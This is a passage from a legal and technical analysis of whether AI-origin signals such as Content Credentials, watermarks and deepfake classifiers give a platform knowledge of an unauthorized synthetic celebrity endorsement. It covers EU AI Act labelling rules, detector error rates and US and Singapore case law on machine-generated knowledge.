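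- No lighter rule applies. An evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work still needs a disclosure, but it can be a discreet one that does not spoil the work, for instance in accompanying notes.

The European Commission has made it harder for platforms to tell whether a use is professional. Its draft guidelines would not have applied the personal-use exclusion to criminal activity or to public deep fakes that might affect debate on matters of public interest. Someone who posted a deep fake of the town's mayor to criticize local policy would have had to label it. The final guidelines drop both limits, and their examples of use covered by the exclusion include making deep fakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. Use still counts as professional if the person regularly earns money from it or is otherwise acting in business.

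The singer clip is one of the easier cases. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include an AI-generated celebrity influencer in an advertisement, and the artistic rule is unlikely to cover a straightforward sales pitch. An investment offer also looks like business activity, even if nobody knows who the uploader is. So a moderator who watched the clip could reasonably conclude that it needed a label. The moderator would rely mostly on the pitch, and the credential would confirm that AI was involved.

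However, the breach would be the missing label, which is required whether or not the singer gave permission. The bank's authorized advertisement is also a deep fake, and the agency breaks the law if it omits the label. The fraudster could comply with Article 50(4) by adding one, and the clip would still be a fraud. The platform can also weaken this ground by showing its own "AI-generated" label. The Commission accepts that deployers may use a very large platform's labeling tools to meet their duty. It is less clear whether a label the platform adds automatically would count as the deployer's disclosure, but viewers would have the information Article 50 is meant to give them.

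Recital 136 of the AI Act supports the same conclusion. It provides that the labeling requirement "should not influence" whether a host finds a particular item illegal, which depends only on the rules that govern the content's legality. The more plausible reading is that a label neither excuses a video that breaks copyright or criminal law nor counts against one that complies, but that breaking the labeling rule itself remains a breach. The Commission's guidelines fit this reading, since they apply the principle to decisions "under other regulatory frameworks". On a broader reading, a platform should ignore labels completely when it decides whether a video is illegal, so a missing label could never make a video illegal content.

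Either reading hurts a plaintiff who wants to use the AI mark as evidence of a likeness violation. If generators must mark everything they make, the mark on the singer clip shows that a company obeyed the law. Treating the mark as suspicious would penalize compliant generators and their customers, while files from generators that ignore Article 50 would look less suspicious.

If a platform knew the clip was illegally unlabeled and left it up, the singer could still argue that it lost its protection against the likeness claim too. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host that has no actual knowledge of illegal content, and it doesn't specify that the host must know about the same illegality the lawsuit concerns. The platform would answer that it didn't know about the likeness violation. That answer seems fairer, since the missing label did not itself harm the singer's rights,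 but the point looks unsettled.

### YouTube's likeness detection

None of this evidence comes from anyone who knows whether the singer agreed. YouTube's likeness detection comes closer, because it connects an upload to a person who can say. YouTube opened the tool to members of its partner program in October 2025. For the singer, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The singer enrolls by showing an identity document and recording a short selfie video, which gives YouTube a reference for the singer's face.
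2. YouTube's software looks for that face in uploaded videos where AI may have generated or altered it.
3. The matches appear in a list in the singer's account.
4. The singer reviews each match and can ask YouTube to remove the video under its privacy rules, make a copyright request if it copies the singer's work, or simply archive the match.

A match alone does not show that a clip is synthetic, since YouTube warns that the list can include genuine footage of the person. But a match combined with the credential fills a gap in the plaintiff's case, because the platform's software would then have detected both the AI label and the famous face without any employee watching the clip.

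The singer's response could supply the missing fact about permission. A removal request stating that the singer never agreed is specific evidence from the person whose permission is in question, and it amounts to a complaint. Archiving the match suggests that the singer doesn't object, though the singer may have archived it in a hurry. If the singer does nothing, the platform learns very little, because the singer may never have opened the list. Even a clear answer may not settle whether permission exists, because a manager may have licensed a performance that the singer has forgotten, and the right to license a recording often belongs to a record label.

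A better version of the tool might let the singer leave a standing instruction, such as "I have not licensed any synthetic performances", and change it at any time. The instruction would then stay current, unlike EMI's old letter in the Vimeo case. If the software found the singer's face in a video whose credential marked it as made by AI, the platform would have strong grounds to think the video was unauthorized. The formal rules for copyright notices, which Disney's email failed to meet in the Veoh case, would not apply to a claim about the singer's face.

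Face matching would only help people who enroll. A face template is biometric data, which EU law lets companies process only on narrow grounds such as explicit consent, so a platform could hardly run the same check for every famous person who has not signed up. If the singer has never enrolled, the platform has only the credential.

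## How often the signals are right

If an origin signal is a platform's only evidence about the singer clip, the plaintiff's argument depends on how reliable the signal is. "Right" here means only that an AI system did make or alter the file. A detector can miss a synthetic file, and the platform then learns nothing from it. It can also flag an authentic file. False flags hurt the plaintiff more, because a platform that sees many of them has good reason to doubt the next flag.

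Error rates differ so much between classifiers, watermarks and signed records that no single figure for "AI detection" means much.

### Classifiers on images

Papers that introduce image classifiers often report nearly perfect scores, but they use test images much like the ones the classifier learned from. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve detectors on newer images, using the settings their developers had released. It used a standard measure called AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random synthetic image a higher score than a random authentic one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

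The best detector scored 0.624 on 10,000 real and modern AI-generated images from a 2026 competition, and five detectors did worse than chance. At cutoffs that flagged only 1% of the authentic images, no detector caught more than 3.8% of the synthetic ones.

They then ran the detectors on 9,115 authentic smartphone photographs (738 for one very slow detector), so every flag was a mistake. The results depended mostly on how the researchers had chosen the cutoff for flagging an image. When they fitted it to fakes from an older generation of models, several detectors flagged 11% of the photos or fewer. When they fitted it the same way to modern AI images, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. An advertised low false positive rate may therefore hold only at a cutoff too strict to catch current fakes.

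Most of those photographs came from phones released before 2018. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes newer phone cameras whose digital zoom and night modes invent details that the lens could not capture. A fan's zoomed-in photo of a real concert may therefore contain some AI-generated pixels. A classifier that flags the photo is right that it contains AI-generated content, but the flag is useless as evidence that anybody faked the concert.

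Platforms can buy better detectors than the ones academics release. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, compared 36 systems on the same 100 images, of which 79 were fake and 21 authentic. The systems were five commercial services, seven general-purpose AI models that can read images, and 24 free detectors. The researchers picked the images by hand to be difficult, with face swaps, stills from AI video and real photographs in which AI had changed one small region. Every system used the same cutoff of 0.5. The commercial services did as follows:

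| Service | Fakes caught (of 79) | Authentic images wrongly flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 (no verdict on one) | 3 |
| Reality Defender | 66 | 2 |
| TruthScan | 28 | 0 |
| Hive | 24 | 0 |
| Sightengine | 20 | 0 |

The three services that never flagged an authentic image also missed at least about two thirds of the fakes. Google's Gemini did best among the general-purpose models, catching 41 fakes with one false flag. GLM-5.2, another general-purpose model, labeled every authentic image fake and was still right 71% of the time, because most of the images were fake. A platform's lawyer should be very suspicious of an accuracy figure that comes without a false positive rate.

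We can't tell from this benchmark whether a detector's false positive rate is 0.1% or 5%. Even a detector that flags 13% of authentic images on average would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a set of 21. Deshmukh and colleagues describe their test as diagnostic and do not offer it as an estimate of accuracy in the field. The test images are also often harder to classify than uploads to a video platform, because 78 of the 100 were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side.

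Why do classifiers do so much worse outside the laboratory? The comparisons that Jia and colleagues collected suggest several separate causes:

- New generators. One detector, FatFormer, got 98.2% of images right on an older benchmark and 76.7% on another with a different mix of generators.
- Unfamiliar subject matter. A detector called SAFE scored 88.4% on images from generators it had not seen, but 58.6% when the kind of picture changed.
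- Re-capture, for example when somebody photographs a screen. DRCT reached 89.6% overall on a benchmark that its developers had adapted it to, and 64.3% on the re-captured images. Several older methods recognized almost none of the re-captured fakes.

In *Déjà VAE* (2026), trained detectors scored 19 to 27 points lower on images that had been resized and saved again as JPEGs, or slightly blurred. People make both kinds of changes every day without meaning to deceive anyone.

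Microsoft's experience is more encouraging. Young and colleagues speculate that the company's own detectors get about 95% of cases right when the generator is known and nobody has tried to mislead them. They cite precision below 70% for off-the-shelf image detectors on hard tests with leading generators, meaning that more than three in ten flags were wrong. The two figures are compatible because the first is for a detector kept up to date against a known list of generators.

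### Video and audio

The singer clip is a video with a voice on it, so the image results are only a rough guide. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a test of 10,000 video clips that resemble those circulating on social media. About 70% of the clips were made or altered with AI. The researchers compressed each clip between one and twenty times, using settings they had measured on real uploads to six services, including TikTok and WhatsApp.

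With the cutoff set so that 1% of real clips were wrongly flagged, the best two of the 18 detectors caught 14% and 11% of the fakes, and the rest caught 4% or less. Flagging clips at random at the same rate would have caught 1%. D3, the detector with the best overall balance, caught 74% of the fakes at its normal settings but also flagged 44% of the real clips.

The study also separated two causes of failure. New generators and unfamiliar scenes cut one detector's AUC from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression. Within five rounds of compression, another detector's AUC fell from 0.93 to almost 0.5, which is chance level.

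These results probably understate how accurate detectors would be on the first upload of the singer clip. The user took the file straight from the generator, so the platform's software can examine it before the platform compresses it. The results are a better guide to the copies that return a week later through other services. All 18 detectors were research systems whose developers had published the code, and a commercial video detector might do considerably better.

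Detection rates also depend on how a video was generated. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports on detectors built from multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text. They caught 70.5% of videos generated from text alone, 42.7% of those generated from text and a starting image, and 28.3% of those generated from text and both a first and a last frame. A convincing video of a particular singer quite likely starts from a picture of the singer, so it would fall into one of the two groups that are harder to detect.

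Audio detectors appear to do much better, at least on one benchmark. Podonos, a company that runs an independent leaderboard, tests them on 4,524 short English clips, half real and half synthetic, and keeps the correct answers private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for Neural Defend, report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that the company's two models came first among the 28 systems in the October 29, 2026 release. Each model made three errors in total, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and missed almost no fakes.

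Other companies' systems varied widely in accuracy. Pindrop's flagged 6.2% of the real clips and missed 3.7% of the synthetic ones. Hive's flagged 2.4% of the real clips and missed 30.5% of the synthetic ones. Reality Defender's flagged 53.7% of the real clips it accepted, though the company's image service had wrongly flagged only two of 21 photographs. Nine of the 11 systems that anybody can download performed close to chance. A court therefore learns very little from a platform's statement that it ran a commercial detector unless the court also knows which detector the platform used, on what kind of file and at what cutoff.

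The leaderboard's clips are clean studio speech in six ordinary file formats, with no music or background noise, and they have not passed through social media. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collected 28 hours of audio of 180 public figures from seven large platforms in 14 languages, and found that existing detectors did much worse on it. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a companion report from the company that leads the leaderboard, found that eleven academic detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50% on that audio. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech, and random guessing would score 50%. Of these tests, the ones on public figures' social media audio are about the closest to the singer clip.

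Changes in audio compression could make detectors even less accurate, even if generators stopped improving. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that familiar formats such as MP3 reduce accuracy moderately, while neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress and rebuild the sound, reduce it severely. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), neural codecs may replace the familiar formats in online video and on social media. A platform that adopted one could find that a detector it tested carefully last year no longer works on real voices.

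### Watermarks

A watermark detector looks for a deliberately added pattern, which is far easier than guessing from the pixels whether an image is synthetic. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the system Google has used to mark more than ten billion of its AI images and video frames. They used 10,000 photographs to test a version that Google offers to partners against 30 kinds of everyday change, such as cropping, filters, added text and compression.

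With the cutoff set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the watermarks after changes of random strength. It found 99.72% when each change was at its most severe setting and 98.06% when the severe changes were combined. Seven watermark models from other developers found between about 54% and 83% in the severe test.

The developer produced these results in its own laboratory, and they cover changes that an ordinary user might make. Heavier AI processing can make detection less reliable. In a benchmark that Jia and colleagues reproduce, one of the most robust watermarks survived almost every attempt to regenerate the image with AI, but detection fell to 36.3% after a generator turned the marked image into a video. The false positive rate in that benchmark was also 0.1%.

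The testers chose the 0.1% false positive rate, so it doesn't show how often a working service is wrong. At that rate, if 20,000 of a million uploads had the watermark, the detector would find about 19,940 of them and wrongly flag about 980 others, so roughly 95% of the uploads it flagged would have the watermark. A platform that wanted to rely on the result in court would probably choose a stricter cutoff and accept a few more misses.

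Detection software can also return "undecided" instead of a yes or no. Gowal and colleagues compare each file's score with the scores of files known to be marked or unmarked, and the software abstains when the score fits neither group well. This keeps both error rates within limits the operator has chosen, but leaves some files unclassified. A platform could fairly say that an "undecided" result gave it no information.

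These percentages cover only accidental errors. Somebody could also forge a signal by making the detector report a watermark in a file that the generator never produced, perhaps to discredit a genuine video. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of watermarks for autoregressive image generators, which found that an attacker with a single marked image might be able to remove or imitate the mark. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks expensive. As one safeguard, they suggest accepting a watermark only if the file also matches a fingerprint that the generator stored when it made the original.

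Test sets can't measure how common watermark forgery is, because that depends on who wants to do it. The risk is low for the singer clip, because a fraudster wants viewers to believe the endorsement and gains nothing by marking the clip as AI-generated. But if a singer really did endorse a product, a rival could forge a watermark on the video to get it removed. A platform that treated every watermark as proof of a fake would be easy to manipulate in this way.

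### Signed records

The odds that a Content Credential would have a matching hash and a valid signature by chance are too small to matter. Mistakes come from what the signer stated and from where the signing took place.

Young and colleagues counted 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a file if its generator had given it a credential, a watermark and a stored fingerprint. Only 20 justify high confidence. In these, either the credential is present and valid and its hash matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored credential whose hash matches. In every other combination, somebody has changed the file, or one of the records is missing or inconsistent. The counts don't measure how often each combination occurs. They expect the checker to find nothing for most files today.

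A signer's statements are reliable only if the signing took place somewhere secure, such as a generator company's own servers. The owner of an ordinary computer controls every program on it, and so can put a valid signature on a false statement. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard therefore lets certificates show how secure the signing environment was, but a platform that treats all valid credentials alike ignores that information.

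A false credential can mark a real video as synthetic or present a synthetic video as a camera recording. The second kind is more troublesome for the singer's lawsuit. Young and colleagues treat it as a realistic attack, which a checker may catch if someone has reported the misuse of the signing certificate but may otherwise miss. If the singer clip had such a credential, it would help the platform, because it would be evidence that the platform had reason to think the endorsement was real.

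An accurate record can also mislead. If someone uses an AI tool to erase a speck of dust from a real photograph, the credential will correctly record that AI modified the image. A platform that reduces this to an "AI" label gives viewers a false impression. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the image was edited so that they can judge whether the edit mattered. That detail would also matter to a court, because the label alone doesn't show whether the edit removed a speck of dust or replaced a face.

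### A million uploads

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 50,000 are synthetic. Its classifier catches 90% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 2% of the other 950,000. All the inputs in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The classifier correctly flags 45,000 files and wrongly flags 19,000, so about 70% of its 64,000 flags are correct.

Jia and colleagues give the general formula. In words, the share of flags that are right equals the correct flags divided by all flags:

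*share right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the share of uploads that are synthetic, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the false positive rate. False flags make the signal much less reliable because authentic files far outnumber synthetic ones.

Suppose that 1% of the synthetic uploads, or 500 files, are unauthorized. If the classifier catches these as often as other synthetic files, it flags 450 of them, which is 0.7% of all its flags. Even a detector that flagged exactly the 50,000 synthetic files would be flagging unauthorized ones only 1% of the time.

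The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the row that borrows both of its error rates from the video test.

| Assumption | Flags | Share of flags on synthetic files | Share of flags on unauthorized files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 64,000 | 70% | 0.70% |
| False positive rate of 10% | 140,000 | 32% | 0.32% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 45,950 | 98% | 0.98% |
| Only 10,000 uploads are synthetic | 28,800 | 31% | 0.31% |
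| 300,000 uploads are synthetic | 284,000 | 95% | 0.95% |
| Catches 14%, false positive rate of 1% (the best result in Liu and colleagues' video test) | 16,500 | 42% | 0.42% |
| 20% of synthetic uploads are unauthorized | 64,000 | 70% | 14% |

The last column can't rise above the share of synthetic uploads that are unauthorized, so only a change in that share moves it much.

A platform can raise that share by looking at a narrower group of files. Suppose 1,000 of the uploads show a celebrity recommending an investment, 400 of those are synthetic, and 280 of the synthetic ones (70%) are unauthorized. The same classifier would flag 372 of the 1,000, of which 252, about 68%, would be unauthorized. A platform ought to take that evidence seriously, but most of the improvement came from knowing what the videos show, which the classifier didn't supply.

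How much a second detector helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two classifiers with the same error rates made their mistakes independently, 99% of the files that both flagged would be synthetic. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 70%. Real detectors fall somewhere in between, and Jia and colleagues warn against treating two detectors trained on the same data as independent evidence.

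Matching fingerprints against a list of confirmed videos can be much more accurate. Suppose 500 of the million uploads are copies of videos that reviewers have already found unlawful. The software recognizes 95% of them, or 475, and wrongly matches one in every 100,000 of the other uploads, or about 10. About 98% of the 485 matches are then copies of unlawful videos, compared with the 0.7% of the classifier's flags that were on unauthorized files. The example assumes a very low rate of false matches, and Gowal and colleagues point out that false matches increase as the database grows. A reviewer still has to check that the new upload isn't, say, a news report that shows the old video to debunk it.

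### What accuracy would make something "obvious"?

The red-flag test sets no numerical threshold for "obvious". A flag that is right 70% of the time is enough to show which answer is more likely, but few people would call that answer obvious when three in ten such flags are wrong.

A high-confidence signed record probably gives a platform knowledge of a video's origin. If the credential on the singer clip is valid, the hash matches, and a known company signed it on its own servers, an ordinary person who had this explained to them would have little reason to doubt that an AI system made the video. The platform could still raise the theoretical possibility that the keys were stolen, but it would need some sign that this had happened. A watermark from a well-tested system is nearly as strong evidence, particularly if it leads back to a stored credential that matches the file.

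For now, the better view is that a classifier score can at most justify human review. Its value as evidence depends on how the detector was tested. A score of 0.93 is decent evidence if the platform has tested the detector on thousands of its own recent uploads, but hardly any evidence if the platform bought the detector and never tested it. Jia and colleagues similarly write that a score may be enough to decide what to review but far too weak for a public accusation.

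A plaintiff has some good replies to this. If the platform's own tests show that nearly every clip scoring above 0.99 is synthetic, the platform could hardly dismiss such a score as guesswork. Detectors may also improve enough to change the answer. On the Podonos audio leaderboard, the leading system's error rate fell from 1.95% in May 2026 to 0.07% in October, and the number of systems above 95% accuracy rose from two to 13. Results like that mostly haven't carried over to messy social media audio so far, but if they did, a score could become about as convincing as a watermark.

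Young and colleagues warn that the more often a detector is right, the more people trust it, so its rare mistakes do the most harm. They are mainly worried about fakes that pass as authentic, but the same problem would affect an innocent uploader who has to prove that a genuine video is genuine.

People often misjudge whether a clip is synthetic, which limits the value of human review as a safeguard. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of their clips to 212 students and 13 AI specialists. The viewers were right about 55% of the time, the same as if they had called every clip fake, and they mistook about a third of the real clips for AI. The specialists did no better than the students. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, reviewers judged real videos to be generated 22.8% of the time, while 633 generated videos fooled all five people who reviewed them.

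So a moderator who opens the singer clip because of a high score should examine the sales pitch and the account's history rather than the singer's hands. The pitch and the history are better guides, and judging them takes no skill at spotting AI.

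## Whether a machine's finding is the platform's knowledge

Often no employee will see the singer clip or the result of its credential check. The platform's software reads the credential as the file arrives, writes the result to a database and perhaps puts an "AI-generated" label under the video. The platform can then argue that it knows nothing about the clip because none of its employees do. No court seems to have ruled on this argument for credentials, but several have considered it for fingerprint matches.

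### Athos v. YouTube

Athos Overseas owns the copyright in many classic Mexican and Latin American films. It sent YouTube many notices about uploads of these films and accepted that YouTube promptly removed every video the notices identified. It sued over the copies they had not identified. Because YouTube's software computes a fingerprint, or hash, of every upload, Athos argued that a single notice gives YouTube what it needs to find the other copies, and that YouTube therefore knows about them.

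In the Eleventh Circuit's *Athos Overseas Limited Corp. v. YouTube, Inc* (2026), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama ruled for YouTube. One of its reasons was factual. YouTube has three matching tools, and none of them works without instructions from a copyright owner:

- Content ID compares uploads with reference files that the owner supplies. The owner decides, region by region, whether to block a match, track it or earn money from it.
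- The Copyright Match Tool lists matches and leaves the owner to request removals.
- Prevent Copies blocks new uploads of a video that YouTube has already removed, if the owner ticked a box on the notice form.

YouTube had offered Athos its tools, but Athos thought the user agreement "monopolistic and abusive" and paid a law firm to search by hand instead. Because nobody had used the tools to look for matches, YouTube's servers held no unread list of them.

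The other reason was legal, and Athos would have lost on it even if YouTube had run the tools on everything. In *Athos*, the judges held that a match could not give YouTube actual knowledge because the tools don't analyze whether the matching video infringes. The uploader might own the film, have a license, or be making fair use of it. The tools "at most produce lists of possible infringement", and YouTube would have to investigate each entry, which the safe harbor does not require. The judges rejected the willful blindness argument for much the same reason.

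A platform that reads Content Credentials on every upload can't rely on the factual reason, since its software has already produced the result. But the legal reason helps the platform more than it helped YouTube. A match would at least have connected an upload to a film whose owner had complained about another copy. The credential on the singer clip doesn't identify an earlier work or a complaint.

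*Athos* leaves open whether software can give a company knowledge. The judges wrote that YouTube lacked knowledge because neither its tools nor its employees had performed any further analysis, which suggests that analysis by a tool might count. In a footnote, they declined to say how the law would apply to a platform with different technology. Suppose a platform gave an AI model the clip's transcript, caption, credential and account history, and the model produced a report explaining why the clip was a fraudulent endorsement. That report would look much more like a conclusion about unlawfulness than a Content ID match does.

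The ruling also leaves open how specific red-flag knowledge must be. Nimmer, the leading US treatise on copyright, says general facts can meet the red-flag test, such as a chief executive's awareness of an article describing the site as a den of piracy. The judges doubted that this works for a video host, which would never know when it had removed enough. They didn't need to decide, because even on Nimmer's view a platform that has received tens of thousands of notices has to remove only the items they name.

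In the Vimeo litigation, the trial court was stricter about human viewing. It ruled for Vimeo on 144 videos in 2013 because no evidence showed that employees had watched them, according to a later opinion in *Capital Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*. However, the court was not dealing with software that had flagged the videos as suspicious.

### How little a Content ID match settles

The composer Maria Schneider and two companies sued YouTube for keeping most copyright owners out of Content ID. The case ended in 2023 before trial, and the published rulings don't decide whether a Content ID match amounts to knowledge. They do show why a match may be weak evidence of whether a use was permitted.

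YouTube said it had a license for all of Schneider's compositions. She had appointed a management company, which handed its duties to a publisher, which signed a broad agreement with YouTube in 2014. Schneider said she had never heard of that agreement and had not approved it. In January 2023, the Northern District of California found so many factual disputes that a jury would have to decide whether the license covered her work. YouTube could not show without a trial that it had permission, even with its own contracts and lawyers to read them, and software that reads only the uploaded file has far less information.

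A few months later, in *Schneider v. YouTube, LLC*, the Northern District of California refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of a class. The plaintiffs had argued that each successful takedown showed YouTube had accepted the owner's claim. The judge thought a takedown was "miles away" from proof of ownership or infringement. YouTube received about two million removal requests through its web form in the first half of 2022. An automated classifier checked most of them for the information the statute requires, and staff consulted lawyers about fair use only 50 to 100 times a month.

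Pirate Monitor, one of the original plaintiffs, dropped out after YouTube accused it of uploading thousands of clips itself and then demanding their removal. If the accusation was true, the clips would have matched Pirate Monitor's films perfectly even though it had permitted the uploads.

### Known images of child sexual abuse

The plaintiff has better precedents in the law on child sexual abuse images. When online companies check users' files against lists of known images, their software sometimes reports a match without anyone opening the file. US law does not require companies to search, but under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a company with actual knowledge of "facts or circumstances" that indicate an apparent violation must report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. As with red-flag knowledge, the company must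 know the facts but need not have reached a legal conclusion about them.

The Middle District of Florida's *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc* asked whether an unopened match is enough. William Lawshe kept legal pornography on Verizon's cloud storage. In 2022 and 2023 the software of Synchronoss, Verizon's storage contractor, matched two of his pictures to NCMEC's list and instantly reported them. According to his complaint, which the judge had to accept at that stage, both pictures plainly showed adults. The second report led to his arrest. He later got the charges dropped, according to *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting "CSAM" That Wasn't* (2025), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

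The software had done the same thing both times, but the list entries differed. NCMEC had tagged the first image "apparent", a label the industry uses when a reviewer thinks the picture clearly shows a child. The judge held that this match triggered the duty to report, even though no employee had looked at the image and the tag was wrong. Otherwise, companies would have to open illegal images to report them. Federal law therefore protected the companies from being sued over that report.

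NCMEC had tagged the second image "unconfirmed", meaning the reviewer could not tell the person's age. The judge held that a match to that tag did not by itself show an apparent violation. The companies had no duty to report the image and so, at this early stage, no immunity. The second report also hurt their case because it claimed, apparently falsely, that somebody had viewed the whole file.

Lawshe argued that a match can't give a company actual knowledge because no "sentient human being" is involved. The judge declined to consider the point because neither of the cases Lawshe cited dealt with how a corporation acquires knowledge. The result still implies that a machine's finding can count as a company's knowledge, since a match that no employee had seen gave the companies enough knowledge to create a legal duty.

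Other courts may read the duty more broadly. The law firm ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026) cites a footnote in *United States v. Lowers*, a 2026 criminal appeal, that the firm interprets as favoring a broad reading. Under that reading, platforms could have to report even an "unconfirmed" match.

### Doe v. Twitter

A victim may also be able to sue over a failure to report. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.* (2025), two boys sent sexual images to someone they thought was a classmate, who then blackmailed them for more. A video of the images later appeared on Twitter, now X. One of the boys reported it and sent his identity document to prove he was in it. Twitter replied days later that it had reviewed the posts and found no violation. It removed them nine days after the first report, only after the Department of Homeland Security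 intervened, and by then they had more than 150,000 views.

The judges held that Section 230 protected Twitter from the claims about leaving the video up, even though Twitter knew from its review what the video contained. Deciding what to remove is a publisher's role, so that knowledge made no difference. But Section 230 did not block the claim that Twitter broke the law by failing to report the video promptly to NCMEC. A company can send a report without monitoring its users or removing anything, so the duty to report does not treat it as a publisher. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether California law lets victims sue for a breach of this duty.

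The ruling therefore supports the plaintiff on the narrow point that a statute can attach an enforceable duty to what a platform knows. It does not settle whether a machine's finding counts as the platform's knowledge, because Twitter had told the boy that it had "reviewed the content" and the judges did not ask whether a person or a program had done so. There is no equivalent duty to report fake endorsements.

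### Does an unopened match reveal what is in the file?

Criminal courts have examined this question more closely, because police often open the reported file without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment generally requires one, but officers may repeat a private company's search if there is "virtual certainty" that they will learn nothing else of significance. If Google's software matched a file and no Google employee opened it, a court must decide whether the officer who opened it learned anything new.

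| Court | Case | Does a match count as a private search? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | No |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (2026) | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (2026) | Yes |

In *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit described how a Google employee would look at an image, decide that it showed child sexual abuse, and add its fingerprint to a list with a code for the type of content. When an identical file turned up in another account, the software reported it with the same code. The judges thought the computer was only saving one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded. Earlier Supreme Court justices had held that the label on a film box did not entitle the police to watch the film. The Eleventh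 Circuit judges rejected the comparison with a fingerprint because software calculates a fingerprint from the contents themselves, whereas a label describes them.

On the other side, the Ninth Circuit stressed in *Wilson* that the officer who opened the files learned vivid details missing from Google's report. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit emphasized that Google had examined someone else's copy and that the defendant's own file was "only hash matched". Privacy rights are personal, so a search of one person's copy could not end another person's rights in theirs. The Fourth Circuit also held in *Lowers* that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in files they store on a cloud service.

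These objections are mostly about privacy and only indirectly about knowledge. In *Maher*, the court accepted that the match "may well have established probable cause" for a warrant, meaning good reason to believe the file was illegal. So these rulings give little support to a platform arguing that it learns nothing from a match on a file no one has opened.

### What carries over to the singer clip

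In January 2026 an appeals court held that matches do not give YouTube knowledge of infringement, and in July the same court held that Google learned from a match what a file contained. The two rulings are consistent. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal whoever has it, so once a person has judged the image, identifying another copy nearly settles whether that copy is illegal. Identifying a copy of a film does not settle whether it infringes, because the same film can be lawful on one account and infringing on another.

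The singer clip resembles the film more than the abuse image, since the same synthetic performance would be lawful with the singer's consent. An earlier human judgment made the match in *Brillhart* so informative, but nobody has yet judged whether the clip is lawful. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search needs human involvement at some point. *Lawshe* supports the same conclusion, because the tag mattered more than the match. The tag "AI-generated" is weaker evidence of illegality than "unconfirmed" was, since the reviewer who chose "unconfirmed" at least suspected a crime.

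The comparison favors the plaintiff much more if a moderator has already reviewed the clip, found it to be a fraud and removed it. If a match then shows that someone has uploaded the identical file again, other than to debunk it, the moderator's conclusion also applies to the new copy, because the endorsement is just as false on the second account. *Athos* would probably still protect the platform against a claim about the soundtrack.

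The fingerprints in *Brillhart* identify only exact copies, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes find more copies, but a near match gives less assurance that the earlier judgment still applies.

### Attributing a program's state to its owner

The remaining general question is when a computer's data counts as a company's knowledge. Traditionally, a company knows what its employees learn in the course of their work. US courts have sometimes extended this rule. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what all its employees knew, so the bank could know something that no individual employee had put together. Even under that instruction, some employee had to know each piece of the information.

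Mihailis Diamantis, a US law professor, argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that this approach will let companies escape liability as they hand decisions from employees to algorithms. He proposes that the law sometimes treat a company as knowing the information stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory if he always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what it contains.

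One objection is that a platform stores every upload, so if storing a file meant knowing what it contains, the platform would know about every unlawful file it hosts and the safe harbors would protect nobody. The notebook example suggests counting only information the company routinely relies on. For the singer clip, that would include a database that generates the platform's AI labels, but not an engineering log that no program or person consults. A platform that labels the clip would know that it is synthetic, but not that the singer had refused permission.

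Singapore's highest court took a different approach in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded cryptocurrency automatically on Quoine's exchange. In 2017 a fault cut off the exchange's price data, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine canceled the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 knew they were a mistake. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened.

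The majority reasoned that the program was deterministic, meaning it did only what its programmer had told it to. The relevant knowledge was therefore the programmer's, up to the moment of the trades. The programmer had set an extreme fallback price in case market data ran out, not to exploit a mistake, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have realized on learning of the trades.

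Software that checks credentials is also deterministic, so under the majority's approach a court would look at what the engineers who wrote it knew. They knew that it would find synthetic videos, and perhaps that some would be frauds, but they knew nothing about this clip. That would favor the platform in nearly every case. Mance's question resembles the objective half of the red-flag test, though that test also requires the platform to be aware of the facts. Neither approach fits a modern AI model well, because its developers did not write its conclusions and often could not predict them.

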